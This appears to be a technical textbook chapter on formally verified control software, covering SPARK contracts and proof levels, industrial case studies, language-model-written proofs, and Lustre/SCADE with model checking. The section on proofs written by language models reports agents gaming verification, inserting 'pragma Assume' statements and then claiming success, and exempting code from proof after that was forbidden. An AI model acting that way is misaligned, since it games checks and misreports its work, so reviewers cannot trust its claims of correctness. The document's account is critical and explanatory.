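Suppose the software for the blade guard keeps a log of how high workers have lifted the cover, and a procedure finds the highest reading. Its declaration includes a contract:

```ada
type Height is range 0 .. 500;   --  millimetres
type Log is array (Positive range <>) of Height;

procedure Find_Peak (L : in Log; Peak : out Height)
  with
    Global  => null,
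    Depends => (Peak => L),
    Pre     => L'Length > 0,
    Post    => (for all  J in L'Range => L (J) <= Peak)
           and (for some J in L'Range => L (J) =  Peak);
```

`Global => null` means the procedure uses no global variables. The `Depends` line means the final value of `Peak` depends only on the log. The precondition requires the caller to supply at least one reading. The postcondition guarantees that no reading exceeds `Peak` and that at least one reading equals it.

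The body examines the readings one at a time:

```ada
procedure Find_Peak (L : in Log; Peak : out Height) is
begin
   Peak := L (L'First);
   for I in L'Range loop
      if L (I) > Peak then
         Peak := L (I);
      end if;
      pragma Loop_Invariant
        ((for all  J in L'First .. I => L (J) <= Peak)
     and (for some J in L'First .. I => L (J) =  Peak));
   end loop;
end Find_Peak;
```

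The loop invariant is a condition that must hold every time the program reaches that line. Here it is the postcondition restricted to the readings examined so far.

SPARK's analysis tool, GNATprove, first checks that the code belongs to the subset. It would reject `Find_Peak` if it were written as an ordinary function that also incremented a global counter.

Flow analysis then traces how data can move through the program. If the programmer forgot the line `Peak := L (L'First)`, flow analysis would report that the loop compares the first reading with a variable that has no value. It also compares the code with the `Global` and `Depends` lines. If someone later adjusted `Peak` by a global variable called `Offset`, the tool would report a mismatch with both. According to AdaCore's *Applying SPARK in Practice*, flow analysis considers only the paths through the code, not the values of variables.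 It is therefore as crude as the check Bagnara and colleagues recommend for uninitialised variables in C, and would also reject their `gain` example.

Dependency contracts can also protect secrets. The MULTOS developers used flow analysis to gain confidence that information in one variable could not leak into another. Chapman notes that even an uninitialised variable can be a security problem, because it might contain part of a cryptographic key left in memory by earlier code.

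GNATprove then generates verification conditions, the logical formulas that together imply that the code meets its contract. For `Find_Peak`, the important ones are:

- the log has a first element, so that the first assignment is valid;
- the invariant holds on the first pass through the loop;
- if the invariant holds on one pass, it also holds on the next;
- when the loop ends, the invariant implies the postcondition.

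The first condition follows from the precondition. The second and third form a proof by induction. Let *p* be the value of `Peak` after the program has examined reading *i*, and *p′* its value after the next reading. If the next reading is higher than *p*, the condition for the first half of the invariant is

(L(j) ≤ p for all j ≤ i) and L(i+1) > p and p′ = L(i+1) ⟹ L(j) ≤ p′ for all j ≤ i+1.

This is true because the earlier readings are at most *p*, which is less than *p′*, and the newest reading equals *p′*. The programmer has to supply the invariant because automatic provers are poor at finding inductive arguments. If the programmer left out the second half of the invariant, the proof of the postcondition would fail even though the code is correct.

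Wherever the program calls `Find_Peak`, the tool generates a further condition that the log isn't empty. It then assumes the postcondition without examining the body again, which keeps the formulas manageable in a large program.

In the last stage, GNATprove passes each condition to automatic provers, chiefly Alt-Ergo, cvc5 and Z3. A prover typically negates the condition and searches for values that make the negation true. If it proves that none exist, the condition holds for every input. If it finds some, they may show the programmer an input on which the code fails. If it runs out of time, GNATprove reports the condition as unproved. The programmer can often help by adding assertions that break the argument into smaller steps. AdaCore warns that the provers have most trouble with division, remainders and floating-point arithmetic.

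Since a redesign completed in 2014, SPARK contracts have been ordinary Ada expressions, so a program can also evaluate them while it runs. Developers who cannot prove a postcondition can test it instead, or leave it in the finished program as a check.

### Five levels of assurance

Developers can stop well short of proving a program fully correct. In *Climbing the Software Assurance Ladder*, Dross, Foliard and colleagues (2019) distinguish five levels of assurance, each of which includes the ones before it. They worked at AdaCore, the defence company Thales, and Altran UK, the successor to the firms that first developed SPARK commercially.

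| Level | What the developers establish | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Stone | The code belongs to the subset | Usually a step towards Bronze |
| Bronze | No uninitialised reads, and data flows as intended | C-130J mission computer |
| Silver | Absence of run-time errors | iFACTS air traffic control tools |
| Gold | Selected safety or security properties | Thales control software |
| Platinum | The complete functional specification | SHOLIS, Tokeneer |

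Lockheed wrote about 80% of the mission computer software for its C-130J transport aircraft in SPARK and ran flow analysis before final integration and testing. Data-flow errors can be very hard to find by testing. Chapman cites a case in which engineers spent about 30 person-days on a test rig without finding a simple data-flow error. Finding and analysing it with the SPARK tool took about one person-hour.

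Britain's air traffic service, NATS, has used iFACTS at its Swanwick centre since November 2011. The system predicts the paths of aircraft, warns controllers of conflicts and replaces their paper strips. Its developers wrote more than 200,000 lines of SPARK, and the SPARK tool generated over 120,000 verification conditions from this code to show that it has no run-time errors.

A Silver proof covers every input, so developers can safely remove Ada's run-time checks to make a program faster. The proof does not cover running out of memory, and it doesn't show that the program does what it is meant to do. For example, a version of `Find_Peak` with no postcondition that always returned the first reading would reach Silver.

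For the Gold level, Thales chose a control program of 70,000 lines. The safety properties concerned which states the system could enter and when. The engineers found that they could express these properties in about 7,000 of those lines, and they proved them without writing any loop invariants.

SHOLIS, which Praxis built in 1996 and 1997, advises a ship's crew on whether helicopter operations are safe. The developers proved its safety-critical parts to the Platinum level and the rest to Silver. Contracts limited which global data each subprogram could use, so the less critical code could not interfere with the critical code. The proofs involved about 9,000 verification conditions. Chapman reports that proof found faults much more cost-effectively than testing did, though Chapman worked for Praxis, which also developed SPARK. Tokeneer, a biometric access system for the US National Security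 Agency, demonstrated that formal methods were practical for secure software.

Altran's engineers use Silver as the default at every assurance level. They consider Platinum only at SIL 3 and 4, and accept Bronze only below SIL 1, when they have other reasons to be confident that run-time errors will not occur.

### What the proofs cost

At the higher levels, developers may write more specification and proof code than executable code. Ghost code is used only for specification and proof, and the compiler normally leaves it out of the finished program. In a library for red-black trees, a data structure for fast searching, the ghost code was five times the size of the program and the contracts were twice its size. In a library for arithmetic on large integers, the ghost code was again five times the size of the program, but the contracts were only a tenth of its size.

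Thales measured the effort in trials in 2016 and 2017 with engineers who knew Ada but not formal methods. One group had two days of training and 20 days of consulting, while the other taught itself with online support. The results that Dross and colleagues report varied greatly with the type of code:

- In a program of about 300,000 lines, the engineers could not remove all the constructs that SPARK excludes, mainly pointers, within the planned five person-days.
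- For a numerical routine of fewer than 10 lines, an experienced engineer set up a working test in under an hour. Writing useful contracts and trying to prove them took about ten times as long.
- For a code generator, reaching Silver took less than half a person-day per few hundred lines. Proving one property about buffer overflow took two more person-days, but the work removed a weakness that had gone unnoticed in a tool Thales had used for 15 years.
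- For the 7,000 lines of control software, reaching Silver took less than a person-day, and so did writing the contracts for Gold.

The numerical routine added a small offset to a time. The first postcondition required the new time to be later than the old one, which does not always hold in floating-point arithmetic. A 32-bit floating-point number holds about seven significant digits, so adding 0.5 to 100,000,000 leaves it unchanged. The weaker claim that the new time is never earlier than the old one also could not be proved without further limits on the inputs. Thales decided not to attempt Gold for numerical code in the near future.

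Converting code to SPARK late in development can cause problems beyond delay. Chapman describes a SIL 4 control system whose developers planned to write ordinary Ada, test it, and then convert it to SPARK. Their design tool had made all the program's data global, and some of the code it generated broke SPARK's rules. Progress slowed sharply when they tried to convert the code, and the integrated system did not meet its requirements.

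Proofs also need maintenance. More than one prover can prove most conditions, but a small percentage depend on a single prover. On a large project, that can be hundreds or thousands of conditions, and a small change to the code or a new version of the prover may make their proofs fail. Somebody then has to repair the proofs, even if the program is still correct. Large subprograms make such failures more likely because they give the provers more facts to search through. *Managing the Proof Context in SPARK* (Dross, Huguet and Kanig, 2026) describes ways to limit those facts, some automatic and others controlled by the programmer.

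### NVIDIA's use of SPARK

NVIDIA is the most prominent recent adopter outside aerospace and defence. AdaCore's *Adoption of SPARK Ushers in a New Era in Security-Critical Software Development* describes a three-month trial in late 2018, in which a small team converted nearly all of two security programs from C to SPARK. NVIDIA had five developers trained in SPARK at the end of the trial and more than fifty by mid-2022. They used it mainly for small, critical components, such as the code that starts a processor and checks that its firmware is genuine.

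AdaCore wrote this account to promote its tools, but some of the details are useful. Cameron Buschardt, an NVIDIA engineer, compared new SPARK modules with equivalent ones in C and found almost identical machine code and no loss of speed. Buschardt also called the first attempts to prove non-trivial algorithms "disastrous". James Xu, who managed a security team, had expected development to take twice as long as in C, but found the delay minor when the team applied SPARK to small, well-isolated components.

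NVIDIA has since moved into automotive safety. In June 2025, AdaCore's *Ada and SPARK Enter the Automotive ISO 26262 Market with NVIDIA* (2025) announced that anyone could use or adapt a reference process for writing vehicle software in SPARK. NVIDIA's *Introduction* to that process explains that it covers individual software units up to ASIL D, the strictest automotive level, but not concurrency, the overall architecture or safety analysis. The German certification company TÜV SÜD reviewed the first version, but this does not guarantee that TÜV SÜD will accept software developed with the process.

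The process allows proof to reduce other work. NVIDIA's *Terminology* distinguishes formal requirements, which developers write as SPARK contracts, from non-formal ones, which they usually write in English. If a unit has two ASIL D requirements in contracts and one ASIL B requirement in English, developers may carry out certain remaining checks with the rigour of ASIL B instead of ASIL D. This applies only to "clean" SPARK, which contains no constructs that a reviewer would need to examine by hand, such as a statement that suppresses a tool message. A single such statement means those checks must again meet ASIL D, the level of the whole unit.

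### Proofs from bad specifications

John Rushby, who studied formal methods in certification for NASA in 1993, pointed out that a proof can mislead even if every step is valid, because the specification may contradict itself or misdescribe the world in which the software runs.

A prover can derive any conclusion from a contradiction. If a procedure's precondition is `Speed > 100 and Speed < 50`, no speed satisfies it, and the prover can establish any postcondition. A call from SPARK code would expose the mistake, because the tool could not prove the precondition there, but a call from C would not. A contradictory postcondition usually makes the proof of the body fail. But if the body is outside SPARK, the tool assumes the postcondition after each call and can then prove anything about the code that follows.

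In *A benchmark for SPARK proof work*, a 2026 forum post, a developer who had translated a set of programming tasks into SPARK reports that four of them had self-contradictory postconditions. No program could have passed these tasks, but each failure had been counted against the language model being tested. The developer now thinks every benchmark should come with a proof that its tasks are possible.

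A consistent specification may still be wrong about the world. `Find_Peak` relies on heights being between 0 and 500. If a damaged sensor sends 65,535, the proof does not help unless the program checks the raw value before converting it to a height. The specification may also omit something its author took for granted. Without the second half of its postcondition, `Find_Peak` could return 0 for a log of zeros and 500 for every other log, and still satisfy the contract. NVIDIA's process lists the assumptions that GNATprove's results depend on, with the step meant to justify each one.

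### Proofs written by language models

Language models suit much of this work because the prover checks every attempt, so a wrong loop invariant only means another try. Early results were modest. Cramer and McIntyre (2025), in *Verifying LLM-Generated Code in the Context of Software Verification with Ada/SPARK*, removed annotations such as loop invariants from 16 SPARK programs and asked OpenAI's GPT-4o to restore them. The proof succeeded with the model's annotations in 50.7% of the test cases.

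AdaCore's *Challenging Agentic AI with SPARK using OpenUxAS* (2026) describes using an agent, a language model that can edit files and run tools by itself, to translate part of a US Air Force research system for cooperating drones from C++ to SPARK. The agent quickly produced about a thousand lines that worked in tests, but it could not prove them to Silver. It had copied C++'s general number types, which gave the prover no limits to work with, and had nested some code more than ten levels deep. It had also copied faults from the C++, such as a calculation that could give the area viewed by a sensor a negative width. An engineer spent a couple of weeks, part-time, helping the agent prove much of the code. The agent then completed the Silver proof alone, using a first draft of written instructions based on that experience.

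Instructions also made a large difference to a much smaller model. *SPARK is now in the vericoding benchmark* reports that a model running on a desktop computer solved none of 26 tasks unaided, and that every failure came from the same missing array initialisation. With a short guide to SPARK idioms, revised over several rounds, the model solved 25. That score is probably somewhat inflated, since a few of the tasks closely resembled ones used to develop the guide.

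The Gold level remains harder to reach. AdaCore's *MARS Rover GNC* (2026) reports an experiment with a Kalman filter that estimates a simulated rover's position from noisy sensors. The agent took about four hours to prove the absence of run-time errors in the filter's code, which is full of floating-point arithmetic that provers handle badly. The filter makes about 13 predictions between satellite position fixes, so the engineer also wanted a proof that its estimates stay within safe limits from one fix to the next. The agent wrote suitable contracts, but neither it nor the engineer could prove them. Instead, they added run-time checks that switch off automatic navigation if the estimates leave the limits.

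Agents can also repair old proofs. *Developing Formally Proven Code with AI* (Ochem, 2026) describes a seven-year-old proof that no longer passed with the current prover. Ochem, AdaCore's product chief, expected the repair to take several days, but an agent did it in about an hour with a few hints.

The largest of these experiments is from the German security company secunet. In *The Prover Is the Judge*, Philipp (2026) used agents based on GPT-5.5 and then Claude Opus 4.8 to write cryptographic and networking software. The collection has 77,700 lines and 49,280 verification conditions, all of them proved. A person wrote the component that accounts for 5,039 of these conditions. The supervisor gave the agents general directions and reviewed their work but wrote none of their code, contracts or proofs. Most of the collection reaches only the Silver level, and the agents proved functional correctness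 mainly for the simpler cryptographic routines.

Philipp estimates that the agents reduced human effort by a factor of 20 to 40. The upper figure comes from FrodoKEM, an encryption scheme designed to resist quantum computers. A junior developer had spent about six weeks, or 240 hours, on a comparable program and Silver proof, while the agent needed about six hours of supervision. The lower figure allows for reviewing the results and preparing the agent's instructions. The ratio is rough because it rests on a single comparison with one inexperienced developer, but that alone cannot explain so large a saving. Model fees for FrodoKEM and two other projects came to €150 in total, too little to offset the saving.

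Some of the saved time has to go into checking that the agent proved what it was supposed to. In an early version of another encryption scheme, the agent could not prove some conditions, so it inserted `pragma Assume` statements, which make the prover accept a condition without proof, and reported success. Philipp noticed this in review and forbade it. The agent then marked many pieces of code as outside SPARK, which exempted them from proof. That setting cannot be banned completely, because code that communicates with the operating system needs it. AdaCore's agent similarly filled the drone code with statements that excused failed checks. A simple search can find all such statements, and NVIDIA's rule for clean SPARK already requires people to look for them.

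A mistaken or missing specification leaves no such trace in the code. The agent's FrodoKEM program always packed two bits of the message into each number, which is right for the smallest version of the scheme but wrong for the larger ones. Every proof passed, and only the published test values for the larger versions revealed the fault. In a program for SSH, a protocol for secure remote login, the agent swapped two inputs in the formula for the encryption keys. No contract specified their order, so the proofs passed again. The program appeared to connect to a standard SSH server, and the fault appeared only when the two sides exchanged their first encrypted message.

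## Lustre and SCADE: control software as equations over time

MISRA C and SPARK each remove parts of a general-purpose language, whereas Lustre grew out of the block diagrams that control engineers have drawn for decades. In these diagrams, signals flow along wires between boxes that add, compare or delay them. A Lustre program is such a diagram written as equations. Paul Caspi and Nicolas Halbwachs created the language in Grenoble in the 1980s. In the mid-1990s, Airbus and the electrical equipment maker Merlin Gerin backed an industrial version called SCADE, with a graphical editor and, later, a qualified code generator named KCG. Colaço, Pagano and Pouzet count about a hundred Level A avionics systems built with SCADE in their paper *Scade 6*.

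### One tick at a time

A controller has to keep up with a machine that will not wait for it. The synchronous model divides time into ticks. At each tick the program reads its inputs, computes its outputs and updates its memory. If iₙ is the input at tick n, oₙ the output and Sₙ the contents of memory, the whole program is a starting state S₀ and one function f:

(oₙ, Sₙ₊₁) = f(iₙ, Sₙ)

The model treats each tick as instantaneous, so every part of the program reads the same inputs, which cannot change during a calculation. Halbwachs, Caspi and colleagues (1991), in *The Synchronous Data Flow Programming Language LUSTRE*, call this a sensible abstraction as long as the real program always finishes reacting before the next event arrives. Developers check this separately by bounding the program's worst-case running time. Under this model, parts that run in parallel always combine in the same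 way, whereas when separate tasks share data under an operating system, the result may depend on which one ran first.

Every variable in Lustre is a stream, an infinite sequence with one value per tick. The constant 2 is the stream 2, 2, 2, and so on, and `x + y` adds two streams tick by tick. An equation holds at every tick. Since each variable has exactly one equation, programmers can write the equations in any order, and a reader can replace a variable by its definition anywhere. The C fragment set `gain` in two separate `if` statements, but in Lustre a single equation has to cover both cases.

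Two operators deal with time. `pre x` is the value of `x` at the previous tick. At the first tick there is no previous value, so the result is undefined, which Lustre's designers write as nil. `x -> y` equals `x` at the first tick and `y` from then on. A node, Lustre's version of a function, can use them to count ticks and to average the last two readings of a sensor:

```
node Examples (x: real) returns (n: int; average: real);
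let
  n = 0 -> pre n + 1;
  average = x -> (x + pre x) / 2.0;
tel
```

| Tick | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| `n` | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| `x` (input) | 4 | 8 | 6 | 10 | 2 |
| `pre x` | nil | 4 | 8 | 6 | 10 |
| `(x + pre x) / 2.0` | nil | 6 | 7 | 8 | 6 |
| `average` | 4 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 6 |

To generate code, a compiler sorts the equations so that the program computes each value before using it, and it turns `pre` into a stored variable. For the average, the C code for one tick amounts to this:

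```c
if (first) { average = x; first = false; }
else       { average = (x + previous_x) / 2.0; }
previous_x = x;
```

SCADE has no pointers or recursion. Pagano, in *Le Langage Scade 6 pour les systèmes embarqués*, contrasts it with C and Ada, which leave some behaviour open and therefore need coding rules such as MISRA's. SCADE is much more restrictive, but it fully defines how its programs behave.

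Some parts of a program need to run less often than others. The expression `x when b` keeps the values of `x` from the ticks at which the Boolean stream `b` is true, and has no value at other ticks. The stream `b` is the clock of `x when b`. An absent value is different from nil, which is a value that exists but could be anything.

### Four checks before any code

SCADE 6, a redesign released in 2008, applies four checks in a fixed order and generates code only for programs that pass all of them.

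It starts with types. Every variable has a declared type, and the type of an array includes its length. If `a` holds five integers, in positions 0 to 4, the compiler rejects

```
y = a[7];
```

A program that passes the type check never gives an operator an argument of the wrong type or reads outside an array. The check also distinguishes functions, whose outputs depend only on current inputs, from nodes, whose outputs may also depend on past values, so a function cannot call a node such as a counter.

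If the program computes an array index at run time, the SCADE programmer has to write `(a.[i] default 0)`, which gives 0 when `i` is out of range. The plain form `a[i]` is unavailable even if `i` is `n mod 5`, which for this counter always lies between 0 and 4, so the programmer has to supply a default that the program will never use. SPARK's provers could show that such an access is safe.

The clock check then makes sure that streams meet at the same rate. Suppose `b` alternates between true and false:

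| Tick | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| `x` | 4 | 8 | 6 | 10 | 2 |
| `b` | true | false | true | false | true |
| `x when b` | 4 | – | 6 | – | 2 |

The compiler rejects `y = x + (x when b)` because `x` produces values twice as fast as `x when b`. If the program paired the first values, then the second values, and so on, `y` would be 4 + 4, 8 + 6, 6 + 2, but the program would have to store the surplus values of `x`. After an hour at 50 ticks a second, 90,000 values would be waiting, and the queue would still be growing. Colaço, Pagano and colleagues (2018) state in *Scade 6* that a program that passes the compiler's checks is guaranteed to be able to run in bounded memory, provided that any functions it imports from other languages do too.

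Some harmless programs fail this check. The streams `a when (y > z)` and `e when (z < y)` have values at exactly the same ticks, but the Lustre compiler designed by Halbwachs and colleagues treats the two clocks as different. Deciding whether two Boolean expressions always have the same value is impossible in general, so the compiler only tests whether substituting definitions can make their texts identical. SCADE 6 uses an even simpler test and compares clocks by name. To pass the check, the programmer can define `above = y > z` once and use `above` in both places.

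Causality comes next. The compiler rejects

```
x = 3 * x + 1;
```

As algebra, this equation has the solution −1/2, but a program would need the value of `x` to compute `x`. Every cycle of dependencies must therefore pass through a `pre`. The counter `n` is acceptable because it depends on its own previous value. In a program that follows this rule, no value depends on itself within a tick, so the compiler can fix the order of the calculations in advance. Each tick then takes a bounded time, again provided that imported functions do.

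The compiler looks only at which variables appear in which equations. It therefore also rejects this pair, which Halbwachs and colleagues give as an example:

```
x = if c then y else z;
y = if c then z else x;
```

If `c` is true, `y` equals `z` and `x` equals `y`. If `c` is false, `x` equals `z` and `y` equals `x`. Both variables always equal `z`, but the order in which the program must compute them changes with `c`.

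Pagano gives a case that is more likely to annoy an engineer. A node has two outputs, one computed from its first input and the other from the previous value of its second:

```
node F (a, b: int) returns (next, old: int);
let
  next = a + 1;
  old = 0 -> pre b;
tel
```

The call `m, n = F(p, m)` feeds the first output of `F` back into its second input, `b`. This is harmless because nothing in `F` uses the current value of `b`. But the compiler normally translates `F` into one C function, which needs both arguments before it can start. It therefore rejects the call unless the programmer asks it to expand `F`, which copies the equations of `F` into the caller. SCADE leaves expansion optional, partly because expanded code is harder to trace back to the diagram.

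The last check concerns initialisation. This node detects the moment when a signal switches from false to true:

```
node rising_edge (a: bool) returns (o: bool)
  o = a and not pre a;
```

At the first tick `pre a` is undefined, so if `a` starts out true, the output of `rising_edge` depends on whatever was in memory. The compiler accepts `rising_edge` as a component but rejects it as the main node, whose outputs go to the machine. Writing `false -> (a and not pre a)` fixes this. The guarantee is determinism, meaning that the same sequence of inputs always produces the same outputs.

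The compiler does this by giving each stream a second type, 0 if it is always defined and 1 if it may be undefined at the first tick. `pre` requires a stream of type 0 and produces one of type 1. The result of `x -> y` has the type of `x`. The result of any ordinary operation has type 1 if one of its operands does. These rules exclude `pre (pre x)`, which is undefined for two ticks, because an arrow can replace only the first undefined value. They also exclude an equation such as `z = y -> 1 + pre z` when `y` may be undefined at the first tick. If it were, `z` would be undefined at every tick, because each value of `z` is computed from the one before.

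The rules ignore the values of conditions, which makes them reject some correct programs. Halbwachs and Raymond, in *Validation of Synchronous Reactive Systems*, use this counter of events:

```
count = if (true -> reset) then 0
        else if evt then pre count + 1
        else pre count;
```

The condition is always true at the first tick, so `count` starts at 0 and the undefined value never matters. But under SCADE 6's rules, a branch containing `pre count` gives the whole expression type 1, and the programmer cannot apply `pre` to it. The equation has to begin with `0 ->` instead.

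Bagnara and colleagues defended similarly crude checking for uninitialised variables in C because it helps reviewers. SCADE's designers chose simple checks for other reasons. An exact answer is impossible in general, but Colaço and colleagues considered using a solver to get closer to one. They decided against it because its running time and error messages would have been unpredictable, and because they would have had to justify its verdicts when qualifying the compiler. Their case for the four simple checks is incomplete. Their 2018 survey reports that the rules are formalised for the whole language but proved correct only for its small dataflow core.

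### What SCADE 6 added

Lustre suits a control law that applies the same formula at every tick. It is awkward for software that changes mode, such as an autopilot that climbs and then levels off, and for software that handles many similar items. SCADE 6 added constructs for both, and its compiler rewrites them into a small core language before generating code. The core contains ordinary operations, `pre`, `->`, `when`, and two operators that Lustre lacked, `merge` and a reset. Its small size makes proof more practical, and researchers have built a verified compiler, Vélus, for most of it.

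`merge` replaced a Lustre operator called `current`, which held the latest value of a slow stream. `current` was undefined until the slow stream produced its first value, which might never happen. `merge(b; u; v)` combines two streams, `u` and `v`, exactly one of which has a value at each tick. If `u` has the values 5, 7 and 6 at ticks 0, 2 and 4, and `v` has 1 and 2 at ticks 1 and 3, the result is 5, 1, 7, 2, 6. The operator passes on whichever value is present, so it needs no memory and can't produce nil.

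The reset is modular, meaning it works on any node without changes to that node. To restart a filter in Lustre, a programmer had to add a reset input to the filter and to every node inside it, then handle that input in each equation with memory. In SCADE 6, `(restart counter every r)(3)` returns all the memory in `counter` to its initial state whenever `r` is true. The manual for Kind 2 (2026), a tool for checking Lustre programs, shows a counter that runs from 0 to 3 and then starts again. With resets at ticks 4, 7 and 8, it produces 0, 1, 2, 3, 0, 1, 2, 0, 0, 1.

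State machines let programmers write a separate set of equations for each mode. In this example from Colaço and colleagues, a value rises by 2 until it reaches 12 and then falls by 1 until it reaches 0:

```
node up_down () returns (o: int32 last = 0)
  automaton
    initial state Up
      o = last 'o + 2;
      until if o >= 12 resume Down;
    state Down
      o = last 'o - 1;
      until if o = 0 resume Up;
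  returns o;
```

The compiler creates a stream that records the active state, gives each state's equations a clock that is true while the state is active, and merges the results. The usual checks then apply. With `until`, the program tests the condition after running the state's equations, and any change of state takes effect at the next tick. With `unless`, it tests the condition first to decide which equations to run. Replacing `until` with `unless` here would cause a causality error, because the program would need the value of `o` to choose the equation that defines `o`.

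The expression `last 'o` is easy to confuse with `pre o`. Suppose a node adds 1 when `c` is true and subtracts 1 when it is false, with the two cases in separate branches:

| `c` | true | true | false | false | true | false |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Branches use `0 -> pre o` | 1 | 2 | −1 | −2 | 3 | −3 |
| Branches use `last 'o` | 1 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

Inside a branch, `pre o` means the value of `o` the last time that branch ran, so the two branches keep separate counts. `last 'o` means the value at the previous tick, whichever branch produced it. Both versions pass all four checks, so only review or testing would reveal that the programmer had picked the wrong one.

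SCADE 6 added array iterators from functional programming. `map` applies an operator to every element, and `fold` combines the elements into one result, such as their sum. In SCADE 5, adding up an array of 100 numbers took an expression with 100 terms. With `fold`, the length is a parameter known at compile time, and the compiler generates a `for` loop with that length as its fixed bound.

The operator that `map` applies can have memory too. Colaço and colleagues describe an interface for a fighter aircraft, where acceleration can make a pilot press the wrong button. The pilot therefore preselects a button, which turns yellow, then confirms the choice with a separate control. The program defines one button as a state machine and uses `map` to create eight of them, each with its own state.

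### Observers

The four checks show that a program is well behaved, but not that it meets its requirements. An alarm that never sounds can pass all of them. In the early 1990s, Halbwachs, Fabienne Lagnier and Pascal Raymond proposed stating requirements as synchronous observers. An observer is a node that reads another node's inputs and outputs and computes a Boolean stream, usually called `ok`, which stays true as long as the requirement holds.

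Halbwachs and Raymond give the example of a system that must respond to danger by raising an alarm before the next deadline:

```
node Property (deadline, danger, alarm: bool) returns (ok: bool);
var wait: bool;
let
  ok = not (wait and deadline);
  wait = not alarm and (danger or (false -> pre wait));
tel
```

The variable `wait` is true when danger has occurred and no alarm has followed. If a deadline arrives while `wait` is true, the requirement has failed.

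Few systems can meet such a requirement in every imaginable environment. Unless the alarm sounds at the same tick as the danger, a deadline might always come too soon. The developers therefore write another observer for what they assume about the environment, here that a deadline never comes earlier than two ticks after danger:

```
node Assumption (deadline, danger: bool) returns (ok: bool);
var one_ago, two_ago: bool;
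let
  one_ago = false -> pre danger;
  two_ago = false -> pre one_ago;
  ok = not (deadline and (one_ago or two_ago));
tel
```

They then connect the system and both observers in one program and try to prove that, for every sequence of inputs, `Property` stays true for as long as `Assumption` has held.

Engineers can write observers without learning a separate logic, and can run an observer on examples to check whether it expresses what they meant. Observers can express only safety properties, which require that something bad never happens. Halbwachs and colleagues consider this enough for most critical requirements. In their example, it matters that a train never crosses a red light, not that it eventually stops. Lustre can refer only to the past, so engineers sometimes have to restate a requirement in terms of past events. For example, "Every danger is followed by an alarm before the deadline"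 becomes "whenever a deadline occurs, either there has been no danger or an alarm has sounded since the last one".

### A proof or a trace

A model checker tries to determine whether `ok` can ever be false. Lustre's original model checker, Lesar, explored the states a program could reach. A program whose variables are all Boolean has finitely many states, so the search gives a definite answer. Newer tools such as Kind 2 translate the program into logical formulas and pass them to automatic solvers, including cvc5 and Z3, which SPARK also uses.

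Take a system that raises the alarm one tick after danger:

```
alarm = false -> pre danger;
```

When we check this against the two observers above, we find a violation at tick 0, where `danger` and `deadline` are both true and `alarm` is still false. This makes `wait` true, so the property fails. The mistake is in the assumption, whose code excludes danger at the two ticks before a deadline but allows it at the same tick as the deadline. We can fix this by also requiring `not danger` at the current tick.

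No trace now breaks the property, but failing to find one is not a proof, since a longer search might succeed. One way to cover traces of every length is k-induction. Let I describe the initial states, T the possible steps from one state to the next, and P the property. For some number k, the tool tries to prove two formulas:

- Base: I(s₀) ∧ T(s₀, s₁) ∧ … ∧ T(sₖ₋₂, sₖ₋₁) ⟹ P(s₀) ∧ … ∧ P(sₖ₋₁)
- Step: P(s₀) ∧ T(s₀, s₁) ∧ … ∧ P(sₖ₋₁) ∧ T(sₖ₋₁, sₖ) ⟹ P(sₖ)

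The base is the claim that the property holds for the first k ticks. The step is the claim that if the property holds for any k consecutive ticks, it also holds at the next one. If the solver refutes the base, the values it finds form a trace that the engineer can replay. If it refutes only the step, the result is inconclusive, because the values may start from a state that the program can never reach.

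This happens with the alarm. If `wait` were true long after the danger had passed, the program could stay in that state for any number of ticks with `ok` true, until a deadline made `ok` false. The step therefore fails for every k. The program never actually enters that state, because an alarm follows each danger and clears `wait`.

The proof needs the extra invariant that `wait` is true only at ticks when `danger` is true. This holds at the first tick. At any later tick, if there was danger at the previous tick, the alarm is now on and `wait` is false. If there was no danger, `wait` was false then, and only new danger can make it true. Under the repaired assumption, a deadline never coincides with danger, so `ok` is always true.

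In SPARK, the programmer has to supply such invariants. *Teaching Synchronous Dataflow Modelling with Learn-Heptagon* (2026) explains that newer model checkers can often find them automatically. An algorithm called IC3, or property-directed reachability, looks for states that are one step away from a violation and tries to show that the program cannot reach them. Each time it succeeds, it adds a fact to the proof. Kind 2 runs IC3, k-induction, a plain search for violations and several invariant generators in parallel, and they share their results.

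In an example from Kind 2's manual, an observer compares two counters, one built from two Boolean variables and the other from an integer that runs from 0 to 3. Each is meant to output true at every fourth tick unless reset. Kind 2 proved in 0.065 seconds, with k = 5, that their outputs always agree. It can also produce a certificate that a separate program checks, so users don't have to trust the model checker.

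For larger programs, engineers can attach contracts to individual nodes. Kind 2 can then check a node using the contracts of the nodes inside it instead of their equations, much as SPARK does with procedures. The result depends on a separate proof that each inner node meets its contract.

As in SPARK, a faulty specification can make a proof worthless. The requirement "if the brake fails, sound the alarm" is trivially true of a model in which the brake cannot fail. Kind 2 lets users write conditional requirements as `check A provided B`, and it tests whether `B` can ever happen as well as whether `A` holds whenever `B` does. *Beyond model checking of idealized Lustre in Kind 2* (Larraz, Viswanathan and colleagues, 2022) describes a test for contracts that no program could satisfy. When the test finds one, it returns the conflicting guarantees and a sequence of ticks that obeys the contract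 but after which the contract permits no next tick.

### When proof becomes hard

Forty Boolean variables with memory give 2⁴⁰ possible states, about a trillion, so visiting them one by one soon becomes impractical. Tools can often still handle large Boolean programs by representing whole sets of states as formulas and by ignoring equations that cannot affect the property. The second technique is easy in Lustre because every dependency is visible in the text. Pouzet (2019), in *Scade 6, a Formal Language for Embedded Software Development*, reports that railway proofs involve formulas with about a million variables and ten million clauses. RATP, which runs the Paris metro, recommends such proofs to its suppliers.

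Programs with numerical conditions are harder to verify. Halbwachs and Raymond describe a metro train that should pass one beacon per second. The program tracks the difference between beacons passed and seconds elapsed. The train counts as early from when the difference exceeds 10 until it drops below 0, and as late from when the difference falls below −10 until it rises above 0. The train can never be early and late at once, but the basic version of Lesar could not prove this. It ignored numerical conditions, so it allowed the difference to be above 10 and below −10 at the same tick.

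Halbwachs and Raymond extended Lesar to recognise contradictions between linear conditions, which only add variables or multiply them by constants. The extended version could rule out a train being both early and late, but not a train jumping from early to late in one tick, which is impossible because the difference changes by at most 1 per tick. Ruling out that jump required another analysis, which computed the range of the difference in each state.

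Kind 2 handles linear arithmetic directly, but Larraz and colleagues note that solvers lack efficient methods for nonlinear arithmetic. A stopping-distance rule such as `v * v <= 2 * a * d` is nonlinear because it multiplies variables by each other. No algorithm can solve every problem of this kind over the integers, and the algorithms that exist for real numbers can take impractically long. Kind 2 may therefore reach its time limit without producing a proof or a trace.

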